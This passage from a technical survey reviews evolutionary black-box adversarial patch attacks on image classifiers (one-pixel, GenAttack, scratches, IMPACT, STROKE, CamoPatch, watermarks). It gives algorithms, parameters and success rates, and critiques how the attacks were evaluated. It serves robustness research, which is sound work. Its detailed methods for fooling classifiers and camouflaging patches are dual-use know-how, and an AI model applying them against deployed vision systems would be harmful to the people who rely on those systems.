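| $b-c$ | 40 | −30 | 160 | −80 | −60 |
| Mutant $v$ | 140 | 65 | 110 | 180 | 30 |
| Random draw $r_k$ | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Child $u$ | 140 | 110 | 110 | 180 | 90 |

Three of the draws are below 0.7, so the child takes x, red and green from the mutant and keeps y and blue from $z$. If the margin loss is 1.2 for $z$ and 0.9 for the child, the child replaces $z$. This happens even if another candidate has a loss of 0.4, because each child is compared only with the candidate it would replace. This rule keeps the population varied for longer than in a genetic algorithm that breeds mostly from its best members. If a mutant's value falls outside the allowed range, the algorithm moves it to the nearest limit.

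The step size adjusts automatically. At first the candidates are far apart, so their differences are large and children land all over the image. As the candidates gather around a good solution, the differences shrink and the search becomes more local. Patch-RS needs a fixed schedule to reduce its step size in this way. The population may also gather around a poor solution, and the differences are then too small to move it elsewhere.

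Some versions pull the population towards its best member. *ColorFD* (2026), which attacks object detectors for satellite and aerial images, adds a second difference, $F(z_{\text{best}}-z)$, to the formula. This speeds up the search, but the population loses its variety sooner.

Differential evolution works better on short lists of numbers than on long ones. A mutant is a weighted combination of three existing candidates, with weights 1, $F$ and $-F$, which add up to one. Without crossover, a population of 50 can therefore explore at most 49 independent directions, however many generations it runs. That is plenty for a list of five numbers, but far fewer than the 1,200 numbers in a freely coloured 20×20 patch. Crossover removes the strict limit by mixing individual values, but a small population still contains little information about so many numbers. *ColorFD* also names an overly large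 search space as a main cause of poor efficiency, and narrows the search to key regions and common features.

### The one-pixel attack

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) was the first well-known use of differential evolution against image classifiers. The attack changed a single pixel, evolving its two coordinates and three colour values together as a list of five numbers. It used a population of 400 for up to 100 generations, with $F=0.5$ and no crossover. One search could take 40,400 queries, including 400 for the initial population.

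On ImageNet, the attack fooled AlexNet, an early classifier, on 16.04% of images. Its untargeted success rates were higher on CIFAR-10, ranging from 22.6% to 35.2% across three networks. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, so one pixel is about 0.1% of the image, compared with 0.002% for ImageNet. The rates were 64–73% on a noisier version of CIFAR-10 from the competition site Kaggle, but some of those images already contained blurring, rotation or random bad pixels.

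Reaching the Kaggle success rates also took many more queries than a single search. Su and colleagues ran a separate targeted attack for each of the nine wrong classes and counted the image as fooled if any attack worked, so one image could take up to 363,600 queries. On ImageNet they ran one untargeted search but stopped it early only when the true class's confidence fell below 5%. The classifier is often wrong well before that, so the search could continue after it had succeeded.

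Later tests give reasons to treat the rates with caution. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) kept the same settings but counted only images the classifier had classified correctly before the attack. Jere, Rossi and colleagues (2019) report in *Scratch that!* that the one-pixel attack fooled a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 on only 5.63% of images within 20,000 queries. The difference may be due as much to the networks as to the attack.

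Su and colleagues print the mutation formula with a plus sign, $a+F(b+c)$, which is almost certainly a misprint for the usual $a+F(b-c)$. With $F=0.5$, the printed formula would double the average value of every coordinate and colour, sending many children out of range.

The same approach extends to several pixels by making the list longer. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) changed five pixels and used the fitness function to limit how visible the changes were, which kept the average change to about 19 levels out of 255 per colour channel. Chen and colleagues also use differential evolution in DevoPatch, the label-only attack that shrinks a pasted piece of another photograph. Its list contains the patch's coordinates as whole numbers.

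### GenAttack

*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applied a genetic algorithm to a much longer list of values, because its targeted attack may change every value in the image, though only by a small amount. The initial population is copies of the image with random noise added. The algorithm carries the best member into each new generation and fills the remaining places by breeding.

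The fitness of a candidate is the logarithm of the target class's odds,

$$\text{fitness}=\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the target class. A softmax function turns the fitness values into selection probabilities, with a temperature that sets how strongly selection favours the best. At a temperature of 1, a candidate with twice the target odds is twice as likely to become a parent. Lower temperatures concentrate breeding on a few candidates, which speeds up progress but reduces variety.

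As printed, the crossover rule favors the worse parent when both parents have negative fitness. The child takes each value from the first parent with a probability equal to that parent's fitness divided by the sum of both parents' fitnesses. Fitness is negative whenever the target class has less than half the probability, which is the case for nearly the whole search. If the better parent has a fitness of −2 and the worse one −6, the child takes only a quarter of its values from the better parent. Using the softmax probabilities instead would avoid this.

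Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients by changing one colour value at a time, using two queries for each. A full estimate for a 299×299 ImageNet image would take 536,406 queries, so ZOO estimates only a few values at a time. GenAttack needed 237 times fewer queries than ZOO on ImageNet, 2,568 times fewer on CIFAR-10 and 2,126 times fewer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The ImageNet result required evolving fewer values and adjusting the mutation settings during the run. The comparison shows that estimating gradients one value at a time takes many queries, but it does not separate the benefit of the population from the benefit of making large random changes.

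Random search with a single candidate now handles both small changes to the whole image, as in Square Attack, and changes to a few pixels, as in Sparse-RS. When Gupta and colleagues tested *STROKE* in 2026, they cited the one-pixel attack as earlier work but used Patch-RS, *IMPACT* and TPA as their baselines.

### Evolved scratches

Between a single pixel and a whole image, Jere and colleagues found a shape that covers many pixels with few numbers. Their attack draws thin lines that look like scratches on a photograph. A straight scratch needs seven numbers, for its two endpoints and its colour. A curved one needs ten: three points $P_0$, $P_1$ and $P_2$, a weight $W$ between 0 and 7, and a colour. The curve is a rational Bézier curve, a standard shape in computer graphics:

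$$B(t)=\frac{(1-t)^2P_0+2t(1-t)W P_1+t^2P_2}{(1-t)^2+2t(1-t)W+t^2},\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

The curve starts at $P_0$, ends at $P_2$ and bends towards $P_1$. A larger $W$ brings it closer to $P_1$, and $W=0$ makes it a straight line. Encoding two curves takes 20 numbers, far fewer than the 1,200 needed for the colours of a 20×20 patch.

Jere and colleagues evolved these lists with differential evolution. On CIFAR-10 they used a population of 50 for 50 generations, with a scale factor of 0.8 and a crossover rate of 0.7. One curve made a ResNet-50 predict the chosen target class on 66% of images, with 711 queries on average. Three curves raised this to 92%, with 899 queries on average, and covered 7.5% of the image.

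ImageNet was much harder. Targeted searches made no progress after several hundred generations, so Jere and colleagues ran only untargeted ones, on 100 images. The table shows their results on ResNet-50.

| Scratches | Success rate | Mean queries | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 curves | 70% | 30,472 | 0.7% |
| 3 curves | 73% | 21,988 | 1.3% |
| 2 straight lines | 33% | 32,198 | 0.56% |
| 3 straight lines | 42% | 25,499 | 0.9% |

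A population of 100 run for 100 generations allows only about 10,000 queries, so the means in the table must come from the other reported setting, a population of 500. The figure for two straight lines is uncertain because the paper gives 60% in one place and 30% in another.

By comparison, Patch-RS fooled a ResNet on 79.5% of images, using a mean of 2,808 queries and covering 0.8% of the image. The scratch attack did worse, even though it searched a smaller set of candidates and had up to five times the query budget. A smaller set makes the search easier only if it still includes plenty of patches that work, and the scratches must have been limited partly because each has only one colour, while a patch can have a different colour at every pixel.

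The choice of fitness may also have weakened the untargeted attack, which maximized the entropy of the classifier's output, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. Like the plain probability of the true class, entropy can favour patches that are far from causing an error. If the true class has 10% and the other 999 classes share the rest equally, entropy is close to its maximum, but the classifier is still right. The targeted fitness was lopsided, giving the logarithm of the true class's probability 50 times the weight of the logarithm of the target's. Halving the true class's probability therefore counted for more than raising the target's from one in a million to certainty.

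The abstract of *Scratch that!* gives a far higher targeted success rate for ImageNet, 98.77%, but for a different attack, whose colour values may lie outside the valid range. An ordinary image file cannot hold such values, so the attacker needs direct access to the network's input. This attack fixed the scratches at random places and evolved a colour for every pixel under them, with a limit of 160,000 queries. It used CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that draws each generation from a normal distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best candidates. With valid colours and fixed positions, CMA-ES succeeded on only about 2% of images, and differential evolution of the colours alone often got stuck in local minima. Jere and colleagues therefore evolved the positions as well, which fits the evidence from Patch-RS that position matters a great deal.

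Jere and colleagues also tested Microsoft's commercial image-captioning service, which returned a caption and a confidence value. With three scratches and at most 2,500 queries, the search lowered the confidence for a photograph of an airliner from 0.87 to 0.25. It also produced several wrong captions and, in one case, no caption. They reported the weakness to Microsoft. They show examples but no success rate, so the test establishes only that such a search can work through a public interface.

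The same group developed the idea further in *Adversarial Scratches* (Giulivi, Jere and colleagues, 2023), which Gupta and colleagues list among the works that *STROKE* builds on.

### How IMPACT evolves several patches

A scratch attack searches few numbers but can draw only simple shapes. Yang and colleagues wanted *IMPACT* to choose the number, outlines, positions and content of the patches together. At 2% coverage of a 224×224 image, the patches have about 1,000 pixels and 3,000 colour values, and the search also has to choose which of the 50,176 pixels to cover. Differential evolution with a population of practical size would make little progress with that many variables. *IMPACT* therefore uses a reduced encoding, a shorter list of numbers that the program expands into a full mask and its content. Yang and colleagues designed this encoding to make the search easier while still allowing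 a wide range of patches.

The attack then has two phases. In the first, differential evolution changes the mask and the content together. In the second, the mask stays fixed and an evolution strategy refines the content. Evolution strategies make new candidates mainly by adding random noise to existing ones, then keep the best. The simplest kind, the (1+1) evolution strategy, has one parent and one child at each step, which makes it a form of random search.

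This order makes sense because a varied population helps most early on, when the search is choosing among very different layouts. Once the layout is settled, the remaining changes are small improvements to the colours, and variety helps less with those. Patch-RS makes a similar shift, shrinking its moves and ending with changes to single colour values. In general numerical optimization, *DE-2LS* (Chauhan and Trivedi, 2026) also adds a local search late in a run of differential evolution with a fixed number of evaluations.

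The first phase evolves both the mask and the content. Separating the two completely can weaken an attack, as *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) found for networks that estimate distance from a single photograph. One version of that attack optimized the content over a whole car, then froze it and used differential evolution to find an outline. This version was much weaker because the outline cut away parts of a pattern that had been optimized as a whole. The same mismatch can arise in attacks on classifiers whenever the content is optimized before the mask.

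A search that can cover any pixels may produce many small specks, which nobody could print and stick onto an object. The final part of *IMPACT* therefore merges nearby regions into larger patches with irregular outlines. Because merging changes which pixels the attack covers, it also changes the classifier's scores, and a tester has to confirm that the merged patches still work.

With a patch covering 2% of the image and a budget of 10,000 queries, *IMPACT* fooled ResNet-50 on 96.4% of ImageNet images in an untargeted attack, with a mean of 1,044 queries. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, its successful attacks took about 710 on average, only about an eighth fewer than the roughly 820 for Patch-RS.

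The reduction in queries was larger when Gupta and colleagues ran both attacks themselves. *IMPACT* succeeded on 95.8% of images, and its successful attacks took about 440 queries on average, compared with about 860 for Patch-RS. Its success rate was about three percentage points higher than that of Patch-RS in both comparisons.

Yang and colleagues credit their results to optimizing all the patch factors jointly. The lead over Patch-RS is consistent with that, but it could also come from using several irregular patches instead of one square.

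### When a population repays its queries

A large population wastes queries on easy images. With a 20×20 patch, Patch-RS fooled VGG on half the images within 429 queries. The one-pixel attack, with its population of 400, would have used nearly all of those queries to evaluate its random starting candidates. With a budget of 10,000 queries, a population of 400 can evolve for 24 generations after the first, and a population of 50 for 199. A single-candidate search can take almost 10,000 steps, each building on the last improvement.

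The case for a population is stronger for hard images, where a single search may get stuck, although a tester can also deal with that by restarting the search. Suppose each search is limited to 1,000 queries and has an independent 20% chance of fooling the classifier on a certain image. Ten attempts then have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, using at most 10,000 queries. A population of ten candidates that never exchanged anything would be equivalent to running those ten attempts in parallel, so a population is only worth using if combining its members improves the search.

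How much evolving a population helps depends on the patch. A single square's colours suit one position and may be useless at another, so combining two good candidates will often produce a bad one. Combining should work better with several separate patches, because a child can inherit whole patches from each parent. But if the patches contribute almost independently, a single-candidate search can also add and improve them one at a time. A population should therefore help most when the parts affect one another enough that a greedy search gets stuck, but not so much that every combination fails.

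*STROKE*, by comparison, keeps one candidate and improves it greedily. It adds thin coloured bars, choosing the best of 25 random proposals each time, and later tries to replace them one by one. The table gives success rates and mean query counts at a nominal coverage of 2% with a budget of 10,000 queries. Gupta and colleagues measured the *STROKE* figures and took the others from the *IMPACT* paper.

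| Goal and attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, *IMPACT* | 96.4% / 1,044 | 95.2% / 1,069 | 95.0% / 1,157 |
| Untargeted, Patch-RS | 93.6% / 1,408 | 94.4% / 1,191 | 91.8% / 1,524 |
| Untargeted, *STROKE* | 98.4% / 796 | 100.0% / 176 | 95.2% / 1,131 |
| Targeted, *IMPACT* | 57.8% / 7,148 | 35.4% / 8,295 | 48.2% / 7,552 |
| Targeted, Patch-RS | 20.0% / 8,885 | 30.8% / 8,425 | 17.8% / 9,057 |
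| Targeted, *STROKE* | 43.0% / 7,544 | 80.0% / 4,417 | 70.8% / 5,684 |

In untargeted attacks, *IMPACT* beats Patch-RS by only 0.8 to 3.2 points, and *STROKE* does at least as well as *IMPACT* on all three networks. On VGG-16, *STROKE* needed 176 queries on average, fewer than it would take to test the starting candidates in a population of 400.

The best evidence that a population helps comes from targeted attacks, where few patches work and the search has more chances to get stuck. On ResNet-50, *IMPACT* reached the target class on 57.8% of images, nearly three times as many as Patch-RS and 14.8 points more than *STROKE*. But on VGG-16 its lead over Patch-RS was only 4.6 points, and *STROKE* beat it by a wide margin on VGG-16 and ViT-B/16. If the population were the main reason for *IMPACT*'s success on ResNet-50, it should have helped more on the other two networks.

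All these comparisons change the patches' shape along with the search method. A proper test would keep *IMPACT*'s encoding and budget and vary only the population size, down to a single candidate with restarts. Jere and colleagues came closest when they tried populations of 5 to 150 in their CMA-ES attack on CIFAR-10. A population of 40 needed the fewest queries. However, they used only 24 images, allowed invalid colours and did not include a single-candidate search.

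Gupta and colleagues varied the number of proposals *STROKE* compares before choosing a bar. On ResNet-50, comparing 10 gave a success rate of 95.4% with a mean of 913 queries, 25 gave 98.4% with 796, and 50 gave 99.8% with 948. Comparing more candidates at each step can therefore raise the success rate while reducing the mean number of queries, even in a search that keeps only the best candidate. This provides some of the benefit of a population, since one poor proposal matters less, without maintaining many different patches.

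An untargeted test can reasonably start with a single-candidate search and save differential evolution for images where that search fails after a few restarts. Most images then need only a few hundred queries, and differential evolution runs only on those where a varied population might help. The query count for those images must include the failed searches.

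## Evolving one patch that blends into the image

Most of the attacks described so far limit a patch's area but not its colours, so their patches are easy to see. *CamoPatch* (Williams and Li, 2023) first looks for a patch that fools the classifier, then brings the patch's colours as close as possible to those of the pixels it covers while keeping the classifier wrong.

A patch that blends in is harder to notice, and its distance from the original image also helps measure the classifier's robustness. An attack may fool two classifiers equally often but require much stronger changes for one than for the other. The distance an attack reaches is only an upper limit on the smallest change needed, because a better search might find a fainter patch that also works.

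### Misclassification as a constraint

In the notation used earlier, where $x$ is the original image, $\tilde{x}$ the patched one, $M$ the mask and $\delta$ the patch's content, the problem becomes

$$\min_{M,\,\delta}\;\|x-\tilde{x}\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{margin}}(\tilde{x})<0,$$

with the same limits on patch size and colour values as before. The $l_2$ distance $\|x-\tilde{x}\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared differences between colour values. The margin loss, which Patch-RS minimizes, is now a condition that the patch must meet.

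This changes which candidate the search keeps after recolouring a patch:

| Which patches fool the classifier | The search keeps |
|---|---|
| Neither | The patch with the lower loss |
| Only one | The patch that fools it |
| Both | The patch closer to the original pixels |

Suppose the current patch has a margin loss of −0.30 and a distance of 0.20, and a new one has a loss of −0.02 and a distance of 0.18. CamoPatch switches to the new patch because both fool the classifier and the new one blends in better, even though the current one has a lower loss.

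The search can therefore finish with a patch that barely fools the classifier. Saving the image rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels, which could be enough to make the classifier correct again. A tester should therefore query the classifier again with the saved file. Patch-RS doesn't have this problem with lossless files, because its colour values are all exactly 0 or 1.

Another way to combine the two goals is to minimize a weighted sum, such as the margin loss plus twice the distance. A patch with a loss of −0.1 and a distance of 0.4 has a sum of 0.7, while one with a loss of 0.1 and a distance of 0.2 has a sum of 0.5. The search would keep the second patch even though it doesn't fool the classifier. The constraint avoids this and leaves no weight to tune.

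For targeted attacks, Williams and Li replace the margin loss with the cross-entropy loss but still require the loss to be below zero. Cross-entropy is never negative, so no patch could meet that condition as printed. A program has to check instead whether the target class is the classifier's top prediction.

### How CamoPatch builds a patch

CamoPatch builds its patch from 100 overlapping, semi-transparent circles on a black square, a technique from programs that evolve imitations of paintings. Each circle has seven numbers: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency. The search therefore adjusts 700 numbers instead of the 4,800 colour values in a 40×40 patch. Colours blend where the circles overlap, which can produce intermediate shades and soft transitions.

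An untargeted run with a budget of 10,000 queries goes as follows.

1. Draw all 700 numbers at random between 0 and 1, place the patch at a random position, and query the classifier.
2. For four queries, leave the patch where it is and change the circles. Each time, add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.1$ to their numbers, and choose between the old and new patches by the rules in the table above.
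3. For the next query, keep the circles and try a new position, drawn at random from the whole image. If the patch fools the classifier at both positions, keep the one where it is closer to the original pixels. Otherwise, decide by simulated annealing.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the query budget runs out.

Step 2 is a (1+1) evolution strategy. A mutation standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to about 25 of 255 levels for colours and, if the centre's coordinates span the patch, to four pixels for its position. The standard deviation stays the same throughout the run, whereas Patch-RS makes smaller and smaller changes.

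Like Patch-RS, CamoPatch takes one position step for every four content steps, but it can propose any position until the end, whereas Patch-RS shifts the patch by shorter and shorter distances. Once the circles match their surroundings, the same colours will usually stand out elsewhere, so most of the late position queries probably achieve nothing.

### When the search accepts a worse position

Simulated annealing always accepts a position with a lower loss. If the new position raises the loss by $d$, it accepts the move at query $k$ with probability

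$$P=e^{-d/t_k},\qquad t_k=\frac{t}{k}.$$

The temperature $t_k$ sets how readily the search accepts worse positions. Williams and Li start with $t=300$, so the temperature is 3 at query 100 and 0.06 at query 5,000. They call this schedule exponential, but $1/k$ falls much more slowly than an exponential late in a run.

Suppose the patch has a margin loss of 1.0 and a new position would raise it to 1.5. At query 100, the probability of accepting the move is $e^{-0.5/3}$, or 85%. At query 5,000, it is $e^{-0.5/0.06}$, or about one in 4,000. After an early move, thousands of queries remain to adapt the circles to the new position, but few remain after a late one.

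The size of $d$ matters as much as the time:

| Increase in loss | Query 50 | Query 500 | Query 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 85% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 43% | 0.02% |
| 2.0 | 72% | 4% | practically 0% |

The right starting temperature therefore depends on whether the scores are logits or probabilities. A margin computed from logits often changes by 2, but that is the largest change possible with probabilities, so $t=300$ would let the position move almost at random for much of the run. The starting temperature should also depend on the query budget. A run of 1,000 queries would end at a temperature of 0.3, ten times the final temperature of a 10,000-query run, so a tester with the smaller budget should start at about $t=30$.

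The rule as Williams and Li describe it can also discard a successful placement. If the patch fools the classifier at its current position but not at the new one, the move can still be accepted under annealing, and often is early in the run. The algorithm returns only the patch it holds at the end, which may no longer fool the classifier. Storing the best successful patch separately prevents this loss and requires no extra queries.

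### Results on undefended classifiers

Williams and Li attacked 1,000 ImageNet images that each classifier had labelled correctly. They used a patch of 40×40 pixels, which covers 3.2% of the image. They allowed 10,000 queries per image and ran every attack ten times with different random seeds. They also adapted Patch-RS to reduce the distance in the same way as CamoPatch. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on the attacked images, followed by the average distance of the successful patches.

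| Classifier | CamoPatch | Patch-RS | Patch-RS adapted to blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 9.7% / 0.09 | 6.8% / 0.63 | 6.8% / 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 10.0% / 0.08 | 15.9% / 0.67 | 15.9% / 0.45 |
| ViT-B/16 | 8.0% / 0.09 | 19.0% / 0.71 | 19.0% / 0.68 |

All the images were correctly classified before the attacks, and the success rate is the share misclassified afterwards. CamoPatch succeeded on 90.0% of images against ResNet-50, compared with 84.1% for Patch-RS, and it led Patch-RS by 11 percentage points on ViT-B/16. It also beat the other attacks tested. TPA succeeded on 53–62% of images across the three networks, the plain rectangles of Fawzi and Frossard on 67–72%, and Rao and colleagues' attack, which uses estimated gradients, on 52–62%.

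On VGG-16, Patch-RS did better by 2.9 points. Williams and Li compared the attacks run by run with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test and found the difference not significant, which is hard to reconcile with how little the results varied between runs. In their ablations on VGG-16, CamoPatch's accuracy figure had a variance of 1.0 over ten runs, or a standard deviation of one percentage point. If Patch-RS varied about as much, it should have done better in nearly every run, and the test would then have found the difference significant. Patch-RS may therefore be the stronger attack on VGG-16.

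The two leads over Patch-RS are also less reliable than they look, because Patch-RS did better with smaller patches in another comparison. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 93.6% of images against ResNet-50 and 91.8% against ViT-B/16 at a nominal coverage of 2%. It reached 84.1% and 81.0% against Williams and Li's classifiers, with 3.2% coverage and the same query budget. Different images or network weights may explain part of this difference, but it is about as large as CamoPatch's lead.

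Such differences are far too small to explain its advantage in distance. On ResNet-50, its average distance was 0.08, compared with 0.67 for Patch-RS and 0.45 for the adapted version. The patches in the opening illustration of *CamoPatch* have distances of 0.01 and 0.014, so they blend in better than a typical result.

The scale of the published $l_2$ distances is unclear, so the ratio between two attacks is safer to use than the absolute figures. The distances cannot be raw $l_2$ values, because if each of the 4,800 colour values in a patch differed from the original by 0.5, the raw distance would be about 35. They would make sense as root mean square differences per colour value, in which case 0.08 would mean a typical change of about 20 levels out of 255. But Williams and Li also report a measure based on absolute differences, which is 0.10 for CamoPatch on ResNet-50. An average absolute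 difference cannot exceed the root mean square, so at least one of the two measures must have some other scale.

### Why Patch-RS blends poorly

Patch-RS sets every red, green and blue value to 0 or 1, which limits it to eight colours. On a mid-grey wall, where all three values are 0.5, each of those colours differs from the wall by 0.5 in every channel, and more queries cannot reduce that difference. Even if the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the search always picks the nearer extreme, the root mean square difference is 0.29.

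The adapted version can choose whichever of its eight colours is closest to the image and move to very dark or very bright areas. It must usually keep some badly matching colours too, because those fool the classifier. The adaptation lowered the average distance by about a third on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but only from 0.71 to 0.68 on ViT-B/16.

The adaptation did not change the success rate of Patch-RS on any of the three networks. This would be expected if the search ignores the distance until it finds a successful patch, then replaces it only with other successful patches. In that case, blending takes extra queries on images where the attack has already succeeded, but doesn't make the attack harder on the others.

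Patch-RS's eight colours help while the only goal is misclassification, because large changes find a working patch quickly. A tester could therefore start with Patch-RS and switch to a method that allows any colour after the first success. The second method's encoding would have to reproduce the first patch closely, or the patch could stop fooling the classifier after the switch.

### Which parts of CamoPatch matter

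Williams and Li tested 16 combinations of settings on VGG-16. The four best all used 100 circles and differed in the remaining settings:

| Content steps per position step | Starting temperature | Mutation size $\sigma$ | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 100 | 0.1 | 10.8% |
| 4 | 300 | 0.3 | 11.7% |
| 1 | 300 | 0.1 | 12.9% |

Williams and Li tried only one other number of circles, 300, which gives the search 2,100 numbers to adjust. They conclude that a (1+1) evolution strategy struggles with so many. They did not try fewer than 100 circles, so a smaller number might work even better. Larger mutations raised the remaining accuracy by two points, and the lower starting temperature raised it by 1.2 points, which is little more than the variation between runs. The average distance was 0.09 in all four cases, so these settings affected how often the attack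 succeeded more than how well its patches blended in.

Annealing made no clear difference on undefended classifiers. The success rate was 90.3% on VGG-16 and 90.0% on ResNet-50 with annealing, and 90.0% on both when the search accepted only better positions. Annealing raised the rate by four points on two networks trained to resist attacks, which fits the idea that escaping from a poor position matters mainly on harder problems. A tester with an ordinary classifier could leave annealing out and avoid having to set a temperature.

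Annealing therefore cannot explain CamoPatch's lead over Patch-RS on ResNet-50. The lead may come from the circles or from how CamoPatch chooses positions. Even without annealing, it draws them from the whole image, which Patch-RS doesn't. Separating these explanations would require testing circles with Patch-RS's shrinking shifts, or coloured squares with positions drawn from the whole image.

### What the tests leave unmeasured

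CamoPatch uses all 10,000 queries on every image because it keeps reducing the distance after its first success. Williams and Li describe the early part of a run as a search for a position and pattern that work, and the later part as blending. They don't report when the first part ends, so their results can't be compared with the mean or median query counts for Patch-RS. A tester who runs CamoPatch should record the query at which it first succeeds and the distance at several points after that.

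An attack that used its whole budget took about 440 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, so attacking 1,000 images one after another would take about five days.

A small $l_2$ distance also doesn't guarantee that people will overlook a patch. Brightening a patch slightly all over can produce the same distance as adding fine coloured speckles, but the speckles may be much easier to see on a plain surface. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025), which describes nearly invisible patches, adds measures designed to follow human or machine perception, including SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure. *IAP* is a white-box attack, so its results don't show what a search using only scores could achieve, but a tester could apply the same measures to CamoPatch's images without extra queries.

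### Hiding an attack in a watermark

A patch can also be visible without looking suspicious. Jia, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-watermark*, place an ordinary logo or line of text over a photograph, as many people do to mark their copyright. The content is fixed, and the search chooses only three numbers: the two coordinates $p$ and $q$ and the opacity $\alpha$. Each pixel under the watermark becomes

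$$\frac{\alpha W+(255-\alpha)H}{255},$$

where $W$ is the watermark's colour value and $H$ the photograph's. The search keeps $\alpha$ between 100 and 200, so the watermark contributes between 39% and 78% of the result. With $\alpha=100$, for example, a white logo changes a colour value of 100 to about 161.

The search method, Basin Hopping Evolution, keeps a population of candidates. For each one, it runs a local search, makes a small random jump, runs another local search from there, and keeps the better result. It then mixes the three numbers of the old and improved candidates to produce children, and a child survives if it lowers the true class's probability at least as much as its parent did.

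On ResNet-101, university logos covering 44% of the image succeeded on 97% of images. The success rate fell to 90% when the logos covered 25% of the image, to 76% at 11% coverage, and to 66% at 6%. These logos are much larger than the patches in the other tests. Wider conference logos did nearly as well with less area. They averaged 58% at the smallest size, at which one of them covered about 2% of the image.

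On ResNet-101, ordinary basin hopping, which works from a single starting point, had average success rates of 63% with conference logos and 79% with university logos, compared with 71% and 82% for the population version. The difference may not come from using a population, because Jia and colleagues did not give the two methods equal numbers of queries. They ran basin hopping for 450 iterations and the population version for three iterations per candidate in each generation, and each iteration includes a local search. They describe the attack as needing only a few queries but give success rates without query counts.

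To test whether the watermark works mainly by covering the subject, they also attacked a face recognizer with the watermark restricted to the areas on either side of the face. An MIT logo succeeded on 62% of images at the largest size tested and on 54% at half that width, so these attacks did not succeed by hiding the face.

Williams and Li included Adv-watermark in their comparison. It succeeded on 68% of images against VGG-16, 65% against ResNet-50 and 64% against ViT-B/16, which is 22 to 28 points below CamoPatch. Its distances were also larger, at 0.13, 0.16 and 0.17. They used its recommended settings, so the watermark may not have had the same area as the 40×40 patches. Still, fixed content is an obvious handicap, because the search can move or fade a logo but cannot give it colours that fool the classifier. The distance also does not account for the reason to use a watermark, which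 is that people may see it clearly without finding it suspicious.

### Other ways to evolve an inconspicuous patch

Other searches try only patches that look realistic. *Patch of Invisibility* (2023) attacks object detectors using an image generator trained on ImageNet, which turns a list of numbers into a natural-looking picture. An evolution strategy changes the numbers until the picture fools the detector. The loss also penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The resulting patch looks like a plausible object or texture but need not match the area it covers.

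Later score-only attacks have applied camouflage to other tasks. In *Evolutionary Black-box Patch Attacks on Face Verification*, Tran, Ly and Luong (2025) evolve 20×20 patches that make a system treat two photographs of one person as showing different people. They compare four genetic algorithms: one minimizes a weighted sum, one prioritizes blending, one prioritizes attack strength, and one keeps a range of compromises between the two, from which a tester can pick the best-blended patch that still works. A population of 80 evolving for 10,000 generations would need about 800,000 queries if each child takes one, which is 80 times CamoPatch's budget.

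A search can also be designed to keep the patch small. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that chooses a patch's position, colours and size together, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. It uses random trials to estimate how to change the colours, and learns from earlier results which positions are worth trying. In *An Evolutionary Algorithm for Black-Box Adversarial Attack Against Explainable Methods*, Williams, Schrouff and Goetz (2025) reuse the semi-transparent circles to mislead methods that explain a network's decisions.

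The newer attacks on ImageNet classifiers are mostly designed to succeed more often with fewer queries. Neither *IMPACT* nor *STROKE* is designed to match the colours of the image. Gupta and colleagues did not include CamoPatch in their comparison, so their results don't show how many extra queries a well-blended patch would need.

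## Choosing which pixels and shapes the search may change

Drawing circles, as CamoPatch does, is one way to reduce the number of values a search must set. Other attacks restrict the search differently, for instance by changing separate pixels or drawing coloured bars. With the same kind of random search and the same query budget, the choice of restriction can change the mean number of queries more than tenfold.

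### How many numbers the search must set

The table gives how many numbers describe one candidate on a 224×224 image. For square patches, this count excludes the two coordinates of the corner.

| Search space | Coverage | Numbers to set | What the search gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame two pixels wide | 3.5% | 5,328 | Changes inside the border |
| 40×40 patch, free colours | 3.2% | 4,800 | Changes outside the square |
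| 20×20 patch, free colours | 0.8% | 1,200 | Changes outside a smaller square |
| 150 scattered pixels | 0.3% | 750 | Large or solid areas |
| 40×40 patch made of 100 circles | 3.2% | 700 | Fine detail and sharp corners |
| 21 strokes of 24×2 pixels | 2.0% | 126 | Patterns within a stroke |

The last row describes *STROKE*, which fixes the length and width of its strokes, so each one needs six numbers: two coordinates for its centre, an angle and three colour values. A 24×2 stroke covers 48 pixels, so 21 of them cover about 2% of the image if they don't overlap. The strokes cannot form a detailed pattern, but they can lie anywhere, so the search can change several parts of an object at once.

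As with the evolved scratches, a shorter list helps only if it can still describe many successful candidates. Williams and Li (2022) tested how many shapes are needed in *Art-Attack*, an earlier attack that evolves semi-transparent shapes. They ran targeted attacks on three CIFAR-10 classifiers with a budget of 10,000 queries. The shapes could lie anywhere, but the attack could change each colour value by at most 0.05. The table gives the range across the three classifiers, and the mean query counts include only successful attacks.

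| Shapes | Numbers to set | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 circles | 35 | 54–59% | 1,142–1,223 |
| 100 circles | 700 | 94–99% | 893–1,089 |
| 5 triangles | 50 | 73–81% | 1,015–1,191 |
| 35 triangles | 350 | 90–96% | 1,061–1,320 |
| 5 rectangles | 40 | 75–83% | 944–1,095 |
| 35 rectangles | 280 | 89–96% | 1,199–1,556 |

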